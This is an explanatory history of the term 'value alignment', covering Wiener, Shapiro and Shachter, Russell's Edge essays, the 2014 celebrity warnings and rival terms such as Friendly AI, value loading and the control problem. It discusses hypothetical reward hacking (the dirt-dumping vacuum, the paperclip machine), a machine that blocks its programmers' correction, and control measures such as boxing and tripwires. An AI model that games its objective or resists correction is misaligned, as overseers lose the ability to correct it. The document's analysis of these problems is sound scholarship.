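# How "value alignment" entered academic and public vocabulary in the mid-2010s

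## The problem behind the phrase and the public warnings of 2014

Value alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objective match what people want. The phrase was rare before late 2014, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it in a short essay. Over the next four years it spread into research papers, a funding call and official statements of principle. Newspapers began to cover AI risk at about the time of Russell's essay. Between April 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each said publicly that very capable machines could be dangerous.

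The history of the value alignment problem overlaps with that of the 2014 public warnings, and people often tell the two as one story. But most of the famous warnings expressed a worry that machines would become too clever to control, without any view about the machines' objectives.

### What an objective is, and how it goes wrong

AI researchers usually describe a system as an agent, meaning something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. To settle what counts as acting well, the designers give the agent an objective: a quantity to make as large as possible. If the quantity scores whole outcomes, its usual name is a utility function. If it gives out points step by step as the agent acts, it is a reward function. In the textbook picture the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility,

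EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s after action a, and U(s) is the score of that outcome. What the designers had in mind when they wrote U appears nowhere in the formula. If they wrote the wrong function, a more capable agent will simply do better at the wrong thing.

The standard small example is a robot vacuum cleaner from the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) retells it from the 2010 edition. The designers ask the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can also empty its dirt container. So it repeatedly sucks up the dirt and dumps it back on the floor. Suppose the room holds ten units of dirt and each unit collected earns a point. A robot that cleans the room and stops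 scores 10. One that then dumps and re-collects the same load a hundred times scores 1,010, and its owner's floor keeps getting dirty again even though every part of the machine is working. Russell and colleagues propose scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead of the dirt collected. If each clean tile earned, say, a point a minute, dumping dirt would lower the score, so the robot would have no reason to do it.

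Russell and colleagues treat this as a question of "validity", which they distinguish from verification. Verification means proving a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still be harmful, because φ might be false in the real world or ψ might poorly describe what people wanted, as in the vacuum cleaner's case. More proof doesn't help here, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" from which to show that satisfying ψ is enough. In ordinary software, too, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

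None of this requires the machine to be conscious, malicious or even particularly clever, but a cleverer machine can do more harm. A vacuum cleaner can take few actions, and its owner can unplug it. In Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of Russell's co-authors, gave the example of a super-intelligent car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. It gets you there, but covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The more a system can do, the more ways it has to satisfy the wording of a request, including ways that the person making the request never thought to rule out.

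### Wiener's machine and Midas's wish

The worry behind "value alignment" is decades older than the phrase. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, lectured on it in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a grimmer example, a machine learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win on points.

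Speed was a large part of Wiener's argument. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. Machines also act faster than people can follow, so a person may understand what a machine is doing too late to step in. Anyone using such a machine therefore has to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener compared this to tales in which magic grants wishes literally, such as the story of the monkey's paw, which grants a man's wish for £200 through compensation for his son's death.

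Russell's preferred example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food, drink and relatives as a result. Russell told Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that a robot could pursue its objective brilliantly and destroy mankind "because it's the wrong objective". Midas was also wrong about what he wanted, so a machine that carried out his order perfectly would still have failed him. Russell concluded that what people ask for is useful but not conclusive evidence of what they want.

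### The warnings, from April 2014 to January 2015

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the film *Transcendence*, in cinemas in the spring of 2014, as the occasion for a short article, the first of the warnings. *The Independent* ran it on 1 May under a headline that opened with Hawking's name alone. It had already appeared in the Huffington Post, and Wei had quoted it in a blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, by 22 April. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Stephen Hawking* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They discussed autonomous weapons, economic upheaval and the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. In the long term, they wrote, AI's impact "depends on whether it can be controlled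 at all".

The article never mentions a wrong objective, which is a little surprising given that Russell signed it and given what he published on his own six months later. The most likely reason is that the article was meant as a call for more research, which is how the University of Cambridge (2014) announced it, and such a call doesn't need to explain the mechanism.

The four also complained that hardly anyone did serious work on the question outside a few non-profit institutes. They named four, and the list is a fair map of the field at the time:

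- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, had Hawking, Tegmark and Russell on its advisory board.
- The Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford, had the philosopher Nick Bostrom as its founding director.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and its first stated mission was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI.
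- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark co-founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers.

So the article was in part an appeal on behalf of institutes its signatories belonged to. Readers in 2014 might have wanted to know this, though it doesn't make the appeal wrong.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the book is about how people should prepare for sharing the world with one. Raw Story (2014) summed up the premise as humanity ceasing to be the most intelligent "animal" on the planet. Bostrom called the task "probably the last challenge we will ever face", a line quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015). Unlike the spring article, Bostrom's work dealt directly with objectives. In a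 2003 paper he had imagined a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Since the goal has no upper limit, the machine has a reason to turn every available resource into paperclips, including the atoms in human bodies. The example has the same structure as the vacuum cleaner example, but with a far more capable agent.

Musk read the book and recommended it on Twitter over the first weekend of August. He wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in a second post he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both posts with the date 3 August. Other reports date the first to 2 August, probably because of time zones. By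 Monday, Newcomb (2014) had reported the story for ABC News in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Musk did not explain in either post how AI would cause harm.

Musk had already talked about AI in a video from April and on CNBC in June, according to Emerj, a website that catalogued his statements from the original recordings. He told CNBC that he had invested in the AI companies DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on the field. When the hosts asked what could be done about the danger, he said he didn't know. Neither appearance drew much attention.

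Musk became more specific in October, on stage with the writer Walter Isaacson at *Vanity Fair*'s New Establishment Summit in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) dates the conversation to Wednesday 8 October. Emerj dates it to the 6th, but the 8th fits better with the other coverage, which starts on the 9th. Musk said the danger lies in a machine that keeps improving itself when "its utility function is something that's detrimental to humanity", words that Geier (2014) also recorded in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. His example was a program designed to get rid of spam e-mail that concludes the best way is to get rid of humans. The crowd laughed, and Isaacson asked whether Musk might be reading too much science fiction. Musk conceded that he probably was.

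Even if it was a joke, this remark came closer to value alignment than any other celebrity warning. Musk used the technical term correctly, and his spam filter, like the vacuum cleaner, goes wrong because the quantity it maximises leaves out nearly everything people care about. He made a similar point in a Werner Herzog documentary. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that the biggest risk was not an AI with "a will of its own" but one that followed the will of the people who set its utility function. His example was a hedge fund whose AI, told only to maximise the value of the portfolio, bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war.

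Musk's best-remembered remark came about two weeks after the summit, on 24 October 2014, when an audience member asked him about AI at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. Miriam Kramer attended as a reporter, and Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes his answer at length. Musk said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He added, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," and compared the situation to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but is mistaken. The comparison describes a loss of control, but it differs from the spam filter example because a demon has bad intentions of its own, while the spam filter's harm begins with an instruction that people wrote. Emerj counts the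 MIT talk as the first of Musk's AI statements to set off a wave of press coverage.

Russell's essay with the phrase "value alignment" appeared in November. Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December, in a BBC interview about the new system Intel had built to help him speak. The system included word prediction from the British company Swiftkey, a basic form of AI, and he was answering a question about this upgrade. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". A longer extract in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* shows that he began the sentence with "I think", a small hedge that the BBC's written story left out.

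Hawking argued that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". But a machine that outperforms people at everything threatens them only if its goals conflict with their needs. Hawking didn't say why they would, and this is the problem that the term "value alignment" names. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", though he too thought that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence.

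Gates came last, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates the session to 28 January 2015. A user had asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Gates did not address encryption. He placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and described two stages. Machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk "and some others", without saying which of Musk's points he meant, and could not understand why some people were unconcerned. He tied the danger to the strength of the machines' intelligence and did not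 mention their objectives.

### Who was speaking

Of the seven people in this chronology, only Russell was an AI researcher. The author notes in The Independent list Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek as physicists. Bostrom was a philosopher who had written about advanced AI for more than a decade. Musk had invested in AI companies, and Gates, in the same Reddit session, described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent that would help people remember things and decide what to pay attention to. Critics soon disputed whether physicists and businessmen had any standing to speak on the subject.

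The similar warnings that Hawking, Musk and Gates gave within a few months were also not fully independent, so they count for less than three separate judgements would. Hawking had written the spring article with Tegmark, and both Hawking and Musk were scientific advisers to FLI. Musk pledged $10 million to the institute in January 2015, the month it published an open letter on AI research, and Gates cited Musk by name about two weeks after the pledge. But Scientific American oversimplified when it reported that all three men were responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. Musk's August posts recommended Bostrom's book, and Hawking's and Gates's remarks answered questions from other people.

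The other large funder in this history, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made AI safety one of its focus areas in 2016. That summer it gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Conn lists the study of value alignment among the centre's primary objectives.

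## Where "value alignment" came from and what it first meant

The words "value alignment" appeared in print twelve years before Russell used them, in a paper about whether people can trust software agents. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter's *User-Agent Value Alignment* (2002) started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal needs incentives to make an agent with other interests serve the principal's aims. For example, a shop might pay its sales staff on commission. Shapiro and Shachter put a machine in the agent's place. Shapiro had relevant training, with a Stanford doctorate in management science and engineering and a master's degree in AI from MIT (SERC, *Daniel Shapiro*).

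### An agent that sees the world differently

A machine is in one way a harder agent to deal with than an employee. A shopkeeper and a sales assistant both know what a satisfied customer looks like, but a machine can perceive and do only a few things, and what its user cares about may not be among them. In Shapiro and Shachter's terms, the machine and its user lack a common problem frame. They identified conditions that must hold before a user can trust such an agent, and they proved that designers can always create those conditions by giving a method for doing so.

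Shapiro and Gervasio, in *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, explained the result more plainly in 2003 and credited it to Shapiro's doctoral thesis of 2001. Write x for the features that enter the agent's reward, y for the features that matter to the user, and a for the agent's action. Structural alignment holds if the action can affect y only by way of x:

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x).

The designers can then set the reward for each x to the utility that the user can expect given x:

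R(x) = Σ P(y | x) × U(y),

where the sum runs over the possible values of y. If you average R(x) over the situations that an action might lead to, you get exactly the user's expected utility for that action. So the agent ranks its actions in the same order as the user would, and picks the one that the user prefers. Shapiro and Gervasio call this functional alignment.

Suppose a self-driving car has a passenger with a goldfish bowl. The car has no sensor for fish, but it registers its own lane changes. If one lane change in ten spills the bowl, and the passenger loses 50 points per spill, then the car should lose 5 points per lane change. This penalty leads the car to protect the fish without representing them. It stops working if the car can spill the bowl in a way that its reward doesn't account for, such as by choosing a lane full of potholes. The car would then get the same reward in that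 lane as in a smooth one, though the passenger would much prefer the smooth one.

Designers can always repair this by letting x include, if necessary, everything the agent observes and does. But someone then has to assess the user's expected utility for every x, and twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations. Good surrogate features, such as lane changes standing in for spilled fish, keep the number down, and Shapiro and Gervasio were still looking for ways to reduce the work. The method also assumes that the user has a stable utility function and can report it.

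In return, the user gets what Shapiro and Gervasio call the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent starts learning from the world.

The same paper describes an experiment that bears on Russell's later argument, though Shapiro and Gervasio used it to make a different point. They ran one driving program on a simulated three-lane freeway with several hundred other cars, and changed only the reward. The "airport" driver lost points for departing from its target speed, and the "safe" driver lost points for coming close to a collision. The "reckless" driver earned points for near misses. The "goldfish" driver lost points for changing speed or lane. It cut in front of other cars less than any of the others did, but it also had the shortest following distance, because a car that resists changing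 speed creeps up on the one in front. Its reward didn't include following distance, so nothing discouraged this unwanted tailgating.

The driving program kept this harmless by fixing which actions were legal and braking in an emergency regardless of the reward, so the reward affected only the choices the program left open. A designer can set such limits for a simulated car with six basic actions, but doing so would be much harder for a household robot.

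Shapiro and Shachter presented their paper at a symposium of AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* also includes papers on safe reinforcement learning, a driver-assistance system and safe learning in primates, so some researchers were discussing the safety of learning machines long before Hawking and Musk did. A 2004 follow-up is probably the paper listed as *Communicating Values to Autonomous Agents* in AAAI's *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation*. The follow-up notes that people hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because the systems seem risky. It attributes this to poor communication, rather than to the usual explanation that agents lack skill, and argues that an agent needs a better representation of its user's interests. It then turns the aim of aligning an agent's objective with human utility into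 a method for building agents that provably serve their users.

Hardly anyone took this up. In October 2020 or later, a contributor to the online discussion *Who Else Prefers AI Alignment to AI Safety* counted 18 citations of the 2002 paper, an average of at most one a year. Its ideas still reappeared in later work. *Incomplete Contracts* compares AI alignment with the principal-agent problem, as does LaCroix (2026) in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, come close to supplying the missing common frame. They trace badly specified objectives to a mismatch between user and agent, and complain that most work on value alignment overlooks it.

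### Russell's argument on Edge

The celebrity warnings led indirectly to Russell's essay. The computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier had read news reports of Musk's and Hawking's remarks, and he discussed them for an hour with John Brockman, the editor of Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish short essays. In *The Myth Of AI*, dated 14 November, Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of a machine takeover was a religious myth expressed in technical terms. He thought the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, because a cheap assassination drone kills people whether teenagers or an algorithm sent it. Brockman asked for comments of up to 500 words, and Russell replied with "Of Myths and Moonshine". Russell already had the idea for the essay before the press coverage, since his textbook had used the vacuum cleaner example years earlier.

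In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against people who were sure that dangerous AI was centuries away, but he acknowledged that none of this proves AI will end the world. He also granted that many arguments for alarm were bad, including those that relied on Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. His own concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

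Russell made the argument most fully in his answer to the 2015 annual question on Edge, which was about machines that think. He wrote that AI researchers take a utility function that somebody gives them and maximise its expectation. They work on searching through possible moves, learning from reward and perception, but not on whether the function is any good. Operations research, statistics and economics divide the work in the same way. Russell imagined a researcher's excuse, that the decisions are great and only the utility function is wrong, and asked why that isn't the AI system's fault. We would blame a person who behaved like that, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

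Russell concluded that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". His example was Bostrom's paperclip machine, whose decisions would be stupid by any human standard, however good its technology.

Russell also described a mechanism in "Of Myths and Moonshine". If the world has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimiser will often push the other n − k to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those. This happens when the variables compete for the same resources. For example, a town might have 100 hectares of land, half of it factories (f) and half of it park (p), and its residents might value the arrangement at √f + √p, which comes to 14.1. A machine told to maximise √f can score higher by turning every hectare of park into factories, because its objective gives parks no value.

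Russell next claimed that a wrong objective does more harm as machines become more capable, and the town shows how that can happen. A weak machine that can convert only 10 hectares lowers the residents' score by half a percent, and they might not notice. With the same objective, a machine that can convert all 50 lowers the score to 10, a loss of 29%. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and gather resources, because both help with almost any task, so people may not be able to step in after the first 10 hectares. He also partly answered Lanier's point about actuators by saying that a machine with an internet connection can already reach billions of screens and most of our infrastructure.

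But the claim doesn't hold in every case. If the stronger machine also finds another 100 hectares for factories, the residents' score climbs back to 14.1 even with no park, and any further land leaves them better off than at the start. The outcome depends on how much the machine adds and whether people can live without what it takes. No number of factories would make up for the loss of the town's only drinking water. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that anyone deciding whether to delegate must weigh an agent's misalignment against its accuracy, and that in some settings even a significantly misaligned agent is the best choice.

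Russell wrote in the 2015 answer that nobody yet understood how much the risk from small errors in value alignment grows as decision-making improves. The slides for his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* list the same question as something to analyse: the potential loss to humans as a function of the error and of the agent's intelligence. So his claim is fairly safe when the objective omits something vital, but it was still a conjecture for small errors.

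### Coffee, tea and reasons for optimism

Russell concluded that research on value alignment belongs inside AI, and he suggested starting with inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's reward function by watching what the agent does. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. The robot learns what its owner values and helps bring it about, but it doesn't come to want coffee for itself.

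In the simplest version, the learner looks for a reward function R under which no other behaviour would have scored higher than the behaviour it saw. There is always more than one. For example, if R is zero everywhere, all behaviour scores the same. So the robot needs assumptions beyond what it observes. The owner may like coffee, or may drink it only to stay awake. Both explanations fit a month of working mornings, but they differ on whether the robot should make coffee on a day off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, find more generally that reward functions, whether written by hand or learned, often mix what a person wants for its own sake with what the person believes will help to get it.

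Russell did not think the problem would be easy in practice. Humans are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and their values vary from place to place. A learner that assumes all behaviour is rational will conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to go on smoking. Slides from a later workshop, which MIRI hosts, include a longer list by Russell that adds "nasty" and "computationally limited".

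Even so, he gave five reasons for optimism. One was that people have written about and filmed a vast number of human actions, and have also recorded their attitudes to those actions. The attitudes are more useful, since the smoker's complaints about smoking suggest that the habit may not reflect what he values. Russell compared this to customary international law, which considers what states do out of a sense of obligation. He also expected machines to share what they learn, to the extent that people's values are shared, and companies to have solid economic reasons to solve the problem as their machines move into homes and onto roads.

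Russell's fourth reason, the weakest of the five, was that learning human values doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. A machine can test a belief about tomorrow's weather by waiting a day, but it can't test a belief about what people ultimately value this way, because two different reward functions can predict the same behaviour and still recommend different actions in a new situation.

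His last reason matters most for what came later. If a machine starts with a very broad range of guesses about what people value and is averse to risk, then before doing anything serious it should talk to people at length and explore their history and literature to find out what they really want. The machine's uncertainty about its objective makes it safer, whereas the usual picture is of an agent that knows its objective and pursues it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later turned the idea into a formal game between a human and a robot. In Russell's informal version, the machine still has to know something about what people care about before it can recognise which actions are serious enough to ask about.

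### Whether AI had to change its goal

Both Edge texts end by urging the field to change its goal from "pure intelligence" to "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". The talk slides call for a fundamental change in how the field defines itself.

That doesn't follow merely from the fact that objectives can be wrong. AI researchers could keep improving how machines maximise objectives, while users or a separate profession learned to write better ones, much as operations research has always worked. To rule this out, Russell must also claim that people can't write good enough objectives for machines that act in the open world, and can't rely on correcting the mistakes afterwards. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* supplies this part of the argument by contrasting the laboratory with the real world. A chess program's designers can state its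 objective completely, because the only aim in chess is to win. Outside such artificial settings, Russell sees very little chance that anyone can specify an objective completely and correctly.

Russell's claim about writing objectives is easy to accept, but his claim about correcting them depends on how capable the machine is. The owner of the vacuum cleaner sees the dirt on the floor and complains to the manufacturer. People could not correct a machine capable enough to stop them, but no such machine existed in 2014, so the urgent part of Russell's case rested on a forecast.

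Russell had a second argument that didn't depend on a forecast. Domestic robots and self-driving cars would soon have to share a good deal of the human value system, so the work was worth doing for their sake. But this argument fits poorly with the call to redefine the field, because if companies already have solid economic reasons to align their robots, they will pay for the research anyway. Russell could reasonably reply that customers only punish the failures they notice, and that the worst failures may first appear in machines too capable to correct. That reply, however, depends on the forecast again.

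Russell's favourite comparison, with fusion research, has the same weakness. He wrote that containment is part of that research and that nobody regards it as a separate subject called the ethics of fusion. But fusion designers have to solve containment because a reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no power, while a badly aligned product can still work well enough to sell.

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), raises a different objection, that the problem is usually stated too broadly. Almost any tool can lead to a catastrophe that its designer didn't want, so a definition that counts every such case makes all technology unsafe. The paper separates "strategic" misalignment, where, as the names suggest, a system works towards the bad outcome, from "agnostic" misalignment, where the system is indifferent to it. It then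 proves that most learning algorithms in practical use do not have the strategic problem as the paper defines it. This is a reason not to treat every faulty objective as a small version of the paperclip machine, but it is a weaker objection to Russell, whose paperclip machine destroys people even though it is indifferent to them.

Proving that AI is beneficial was also a demanding goal, since nobody had a formal definition even of "beneficial". The proposal appears on the talk slides as "Provably* beneficial* AI", with an asterisk after both words. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes the assumption that human preferences, which researchers usually write as a reward or utility function, adequately represent human values. If the paper is right, AI researchers may well need a goal other than finding the correct utility function.

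Russell's argument therefore gives AI researchers good reason to study where objectives come from. The case for redefining the field was weaker in 2014, because it depended on how capable machines would become and how soon. In the later workshop slides, the demand to redefine the field became a question: "Can we change the way AI defines itself?"

### Who coined the phrase

By January 2017 people outside computer science were crediting Russell with the name. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a blog post written after a conference on beneficial AI, attributes the term to him and quotes "Of Myths and Moonshine". MIRI's staff also credit him. One of them recalled that Russell suggested the term to the institute in 2014, before anyone had used it in public, and that MIRI then adopted the broader "AI alignment". Another person remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell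 had named the problem.

Russell seems to have denied coining the name of the problem, according to someone who asked him at an event they co-hosted.

All of these are recollections, and only the MIRI staff member's is first-hand on the key point. They also conflict less than they appear to, since a person can suggest a term without having invented it. Nobody recorded the exact wording of the question Russell was asked, but the person asking wanted to find out where "AI alignment" came from, so Russell may have been disclaiming that name, which MIRI chose.

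As far as anyone has found, Shapiro and Shachter were the first to use "value alignment" for the match between a machine's objective and a person's utility, in the title of their 2002 paper, though later users got the phrase from Russell. Nobody has documented a link between the paper and Russell's use of the phrase. The contributor who counted the paper's citations thought it plausible that Russell's phrase came from it, "or not". Both the paper and Russell compare the machine's objective with human utility and draw on economics, and both the 2004 follow-up and Russell's essay promise proof. But people who think about delegation commonly talk of aligning interests, and the paper has few citations, so independent invention seems more likely.

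The two uses also differed in scope. Shapiro and Shachter had one user and one agent in mind, and the user could in principle answer questions about every situation. Russell wrote of the values of the whole human race, which are "very difficult to pin down". The word "value" meant much the same in both. Russell later explained in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that he uses it in the technical sense, roughly as a synonym for utility, which measures how desirable anything is "from pizza to paradise". Many readers thought he meant moral values and asked whose.

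The meaning has since moved further from equality between two functions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 articles, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that must balance conflicting ethical and political demands. Russell never used the word "alignment" consistently. He later spoke of "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and by 2019 he had settled on "the problem of control".

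## The competing names: Friendly AI, value loading, control and AI alignment

Others besides Russell were looking for a name. Yudkowsky had written about "Friendly AI" since 2001, Bostrom's 2014 book used "value loading" and "the control problem", and MIRI adopted "AI alignment" at the end of that year. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the vocabulary became more standardised in the years when Yudkowsky and Bostrom did their early work. But the names still meant different things, and people who used different names could disagree about whether the same machine was a success.

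Three imaginary machines show how these terms differ. A stubborn machine has learned nearly everything that people value, but it stops its programmers from fixing a remaining mistake. An obedient machine does exactly what its owner wants, which is to take over a country by force. A weak machine has a badly wrong objective but is too limited to do any damage.

The obedient machine is not value-aligned in Russell's sense, because its objective matches one person's wishes to the detriment of everyone else. The weak machine also fails, because its objective is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. The stubborn machine comes close because its objective is nearly right, though Russell admitted that nobody knew how much harm a small error would do. Its refusal to accept repairs is a separate fault that the phrase "value alignment" doesn't obviously cover.

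### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky defined "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He announced a first version of the paper to a mailing list on 18 April, under the subject line *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, and launched version 1.0 on 15 June.

Yudkowsky wrote that the name "Friendly AI" referred to behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and did not imply any particular design inside the machine, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. An AI with the right objective could therefore still fail to be Friendly by making a mistake. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly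 traffic controller would send cars to whichever side is actually safer. A controller that wanted fewer accidents but picked the more dangerous side would have aligned values, but its actions wouldn't be Friendly.

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to do more than obey its programmers. A perfect one would take the Friendly action even if one programmer was wrong about what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were. He also rejected any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He thought such solutions might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term".

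### Value learning and value loading

"Value learning" is a narrower term. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the problem that a reinforcement learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as it can, has a goal that doesn't match human goals. Dewey proposed "value learners", which start out not knowing the right utility function and look for evidence about it. In the notation of the textbook formula, such an agent maximises

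EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ P(U | s) × U(s),

where the second sum runs over all the utility functions that the agent considers possible. P(U | s) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything the agent has seen by the time it reaches outcome s.

Somebody still has to write the rule for P(U | s), and a mistake in that rule can produce a machine that resists correction. Suppose the rule treats every smile as proof of approval, and the programmers want to change it. The machine predicts 1,000 smiles if it blocks the change and 100 if it allows it. It scores both futures with its current rule, so it blocks the change. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made the general point that a machine could learn values from people and still have an incentive to resist changes to the way it learns them.

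"Value loading" covers any method of getting values into a machine. Bostrom asked how to cause an AI to pursue your goals, according to *Superintelligence 20*, the notes of an online group that read his book chapter by chapter. His candidate methods included writing the values in by hand, selecting machines as evolution selected people, and rewarding good behaviour. A machine might also acquire values through experience, as people seem to, or start with temporary values that its makers later replace. He then turned to another method, value learning. Bostrom (2014) used the term "value loading" again that December in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, which looked for fallback options in case the best solutions proved too hard.

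Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, credited the term to Bostrom but changed its meaning slightly. He described the problem as building superintelligences that want outcomes that are, "for lack of a better short phrase", good. Because a user's goals may not be good, an obedient machine would meet the reading group's definition but not Yudkowsky's. Members of the reading group were also unsure of the term's scope. One asked whether it meant working out what we want, writing that down formally, or making it the machine's motive. Another answered that only the last of these was value loading, and someone replied that almost all the difficulty would then lie in the other two.

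The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that value loading was especially hard. In a response to Bostrom quoted in the group's notes, he argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand their morals well, and that it was hard to see why getting it to follow them should then be difficult. He suggested giving the machine a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people had to be dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate their preferences.

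Soares and Fallenstein answer this well in their agenda. People know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet they still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise understand exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. Davis's list would work only if the machine were motivated to respect it, and giving it that motive is the value loading problem.

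### The control problem

Bostrom's other term, "the control problem", was broader. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (August 2014), a summary, the philosopher John Danaher described it as the problem engineers face in getting a superintelligence to behave in a way consistent with human flourishing. They can choose the machine's motives, which includes value loading, or limit what it can do whatever its motives are. The term "value alignment" leaves out the second approach.

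Another set of the reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 13*, lists ways to limit a machine. Its makers can put it in a "box" with little contact with the outside world, or "stunt" it by restricting its abilities or information. They can set tripwires, testing the machine without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. They can also arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating.

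The weak machine therefore counts as a success for control, as long as it stays weak. Bostrom considered such limits a short-term measure, and according to the reading group's notes, a limited machine might also soon fall behind an unlimited one built by somebody less careful. The philosopher Carlsmith later dealt with this in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* by including two goals in his definition. The first is avoiding a loss of control, and the second, which a machine too weak to be dangerous doesn't meet, is getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI.

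The obedient machine is harder to classify. The notes divide the control problem into the old principal-agent problem of getting employees to do what a sponsor wants and a new one of getting an AI to do what its developer wants. If the would-be dictator built the machine himself, he has solved the new problem, but he has failed by the standard of human flourishing, which Danaher's summary mentions.

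### MIRI's switch to "alignment"

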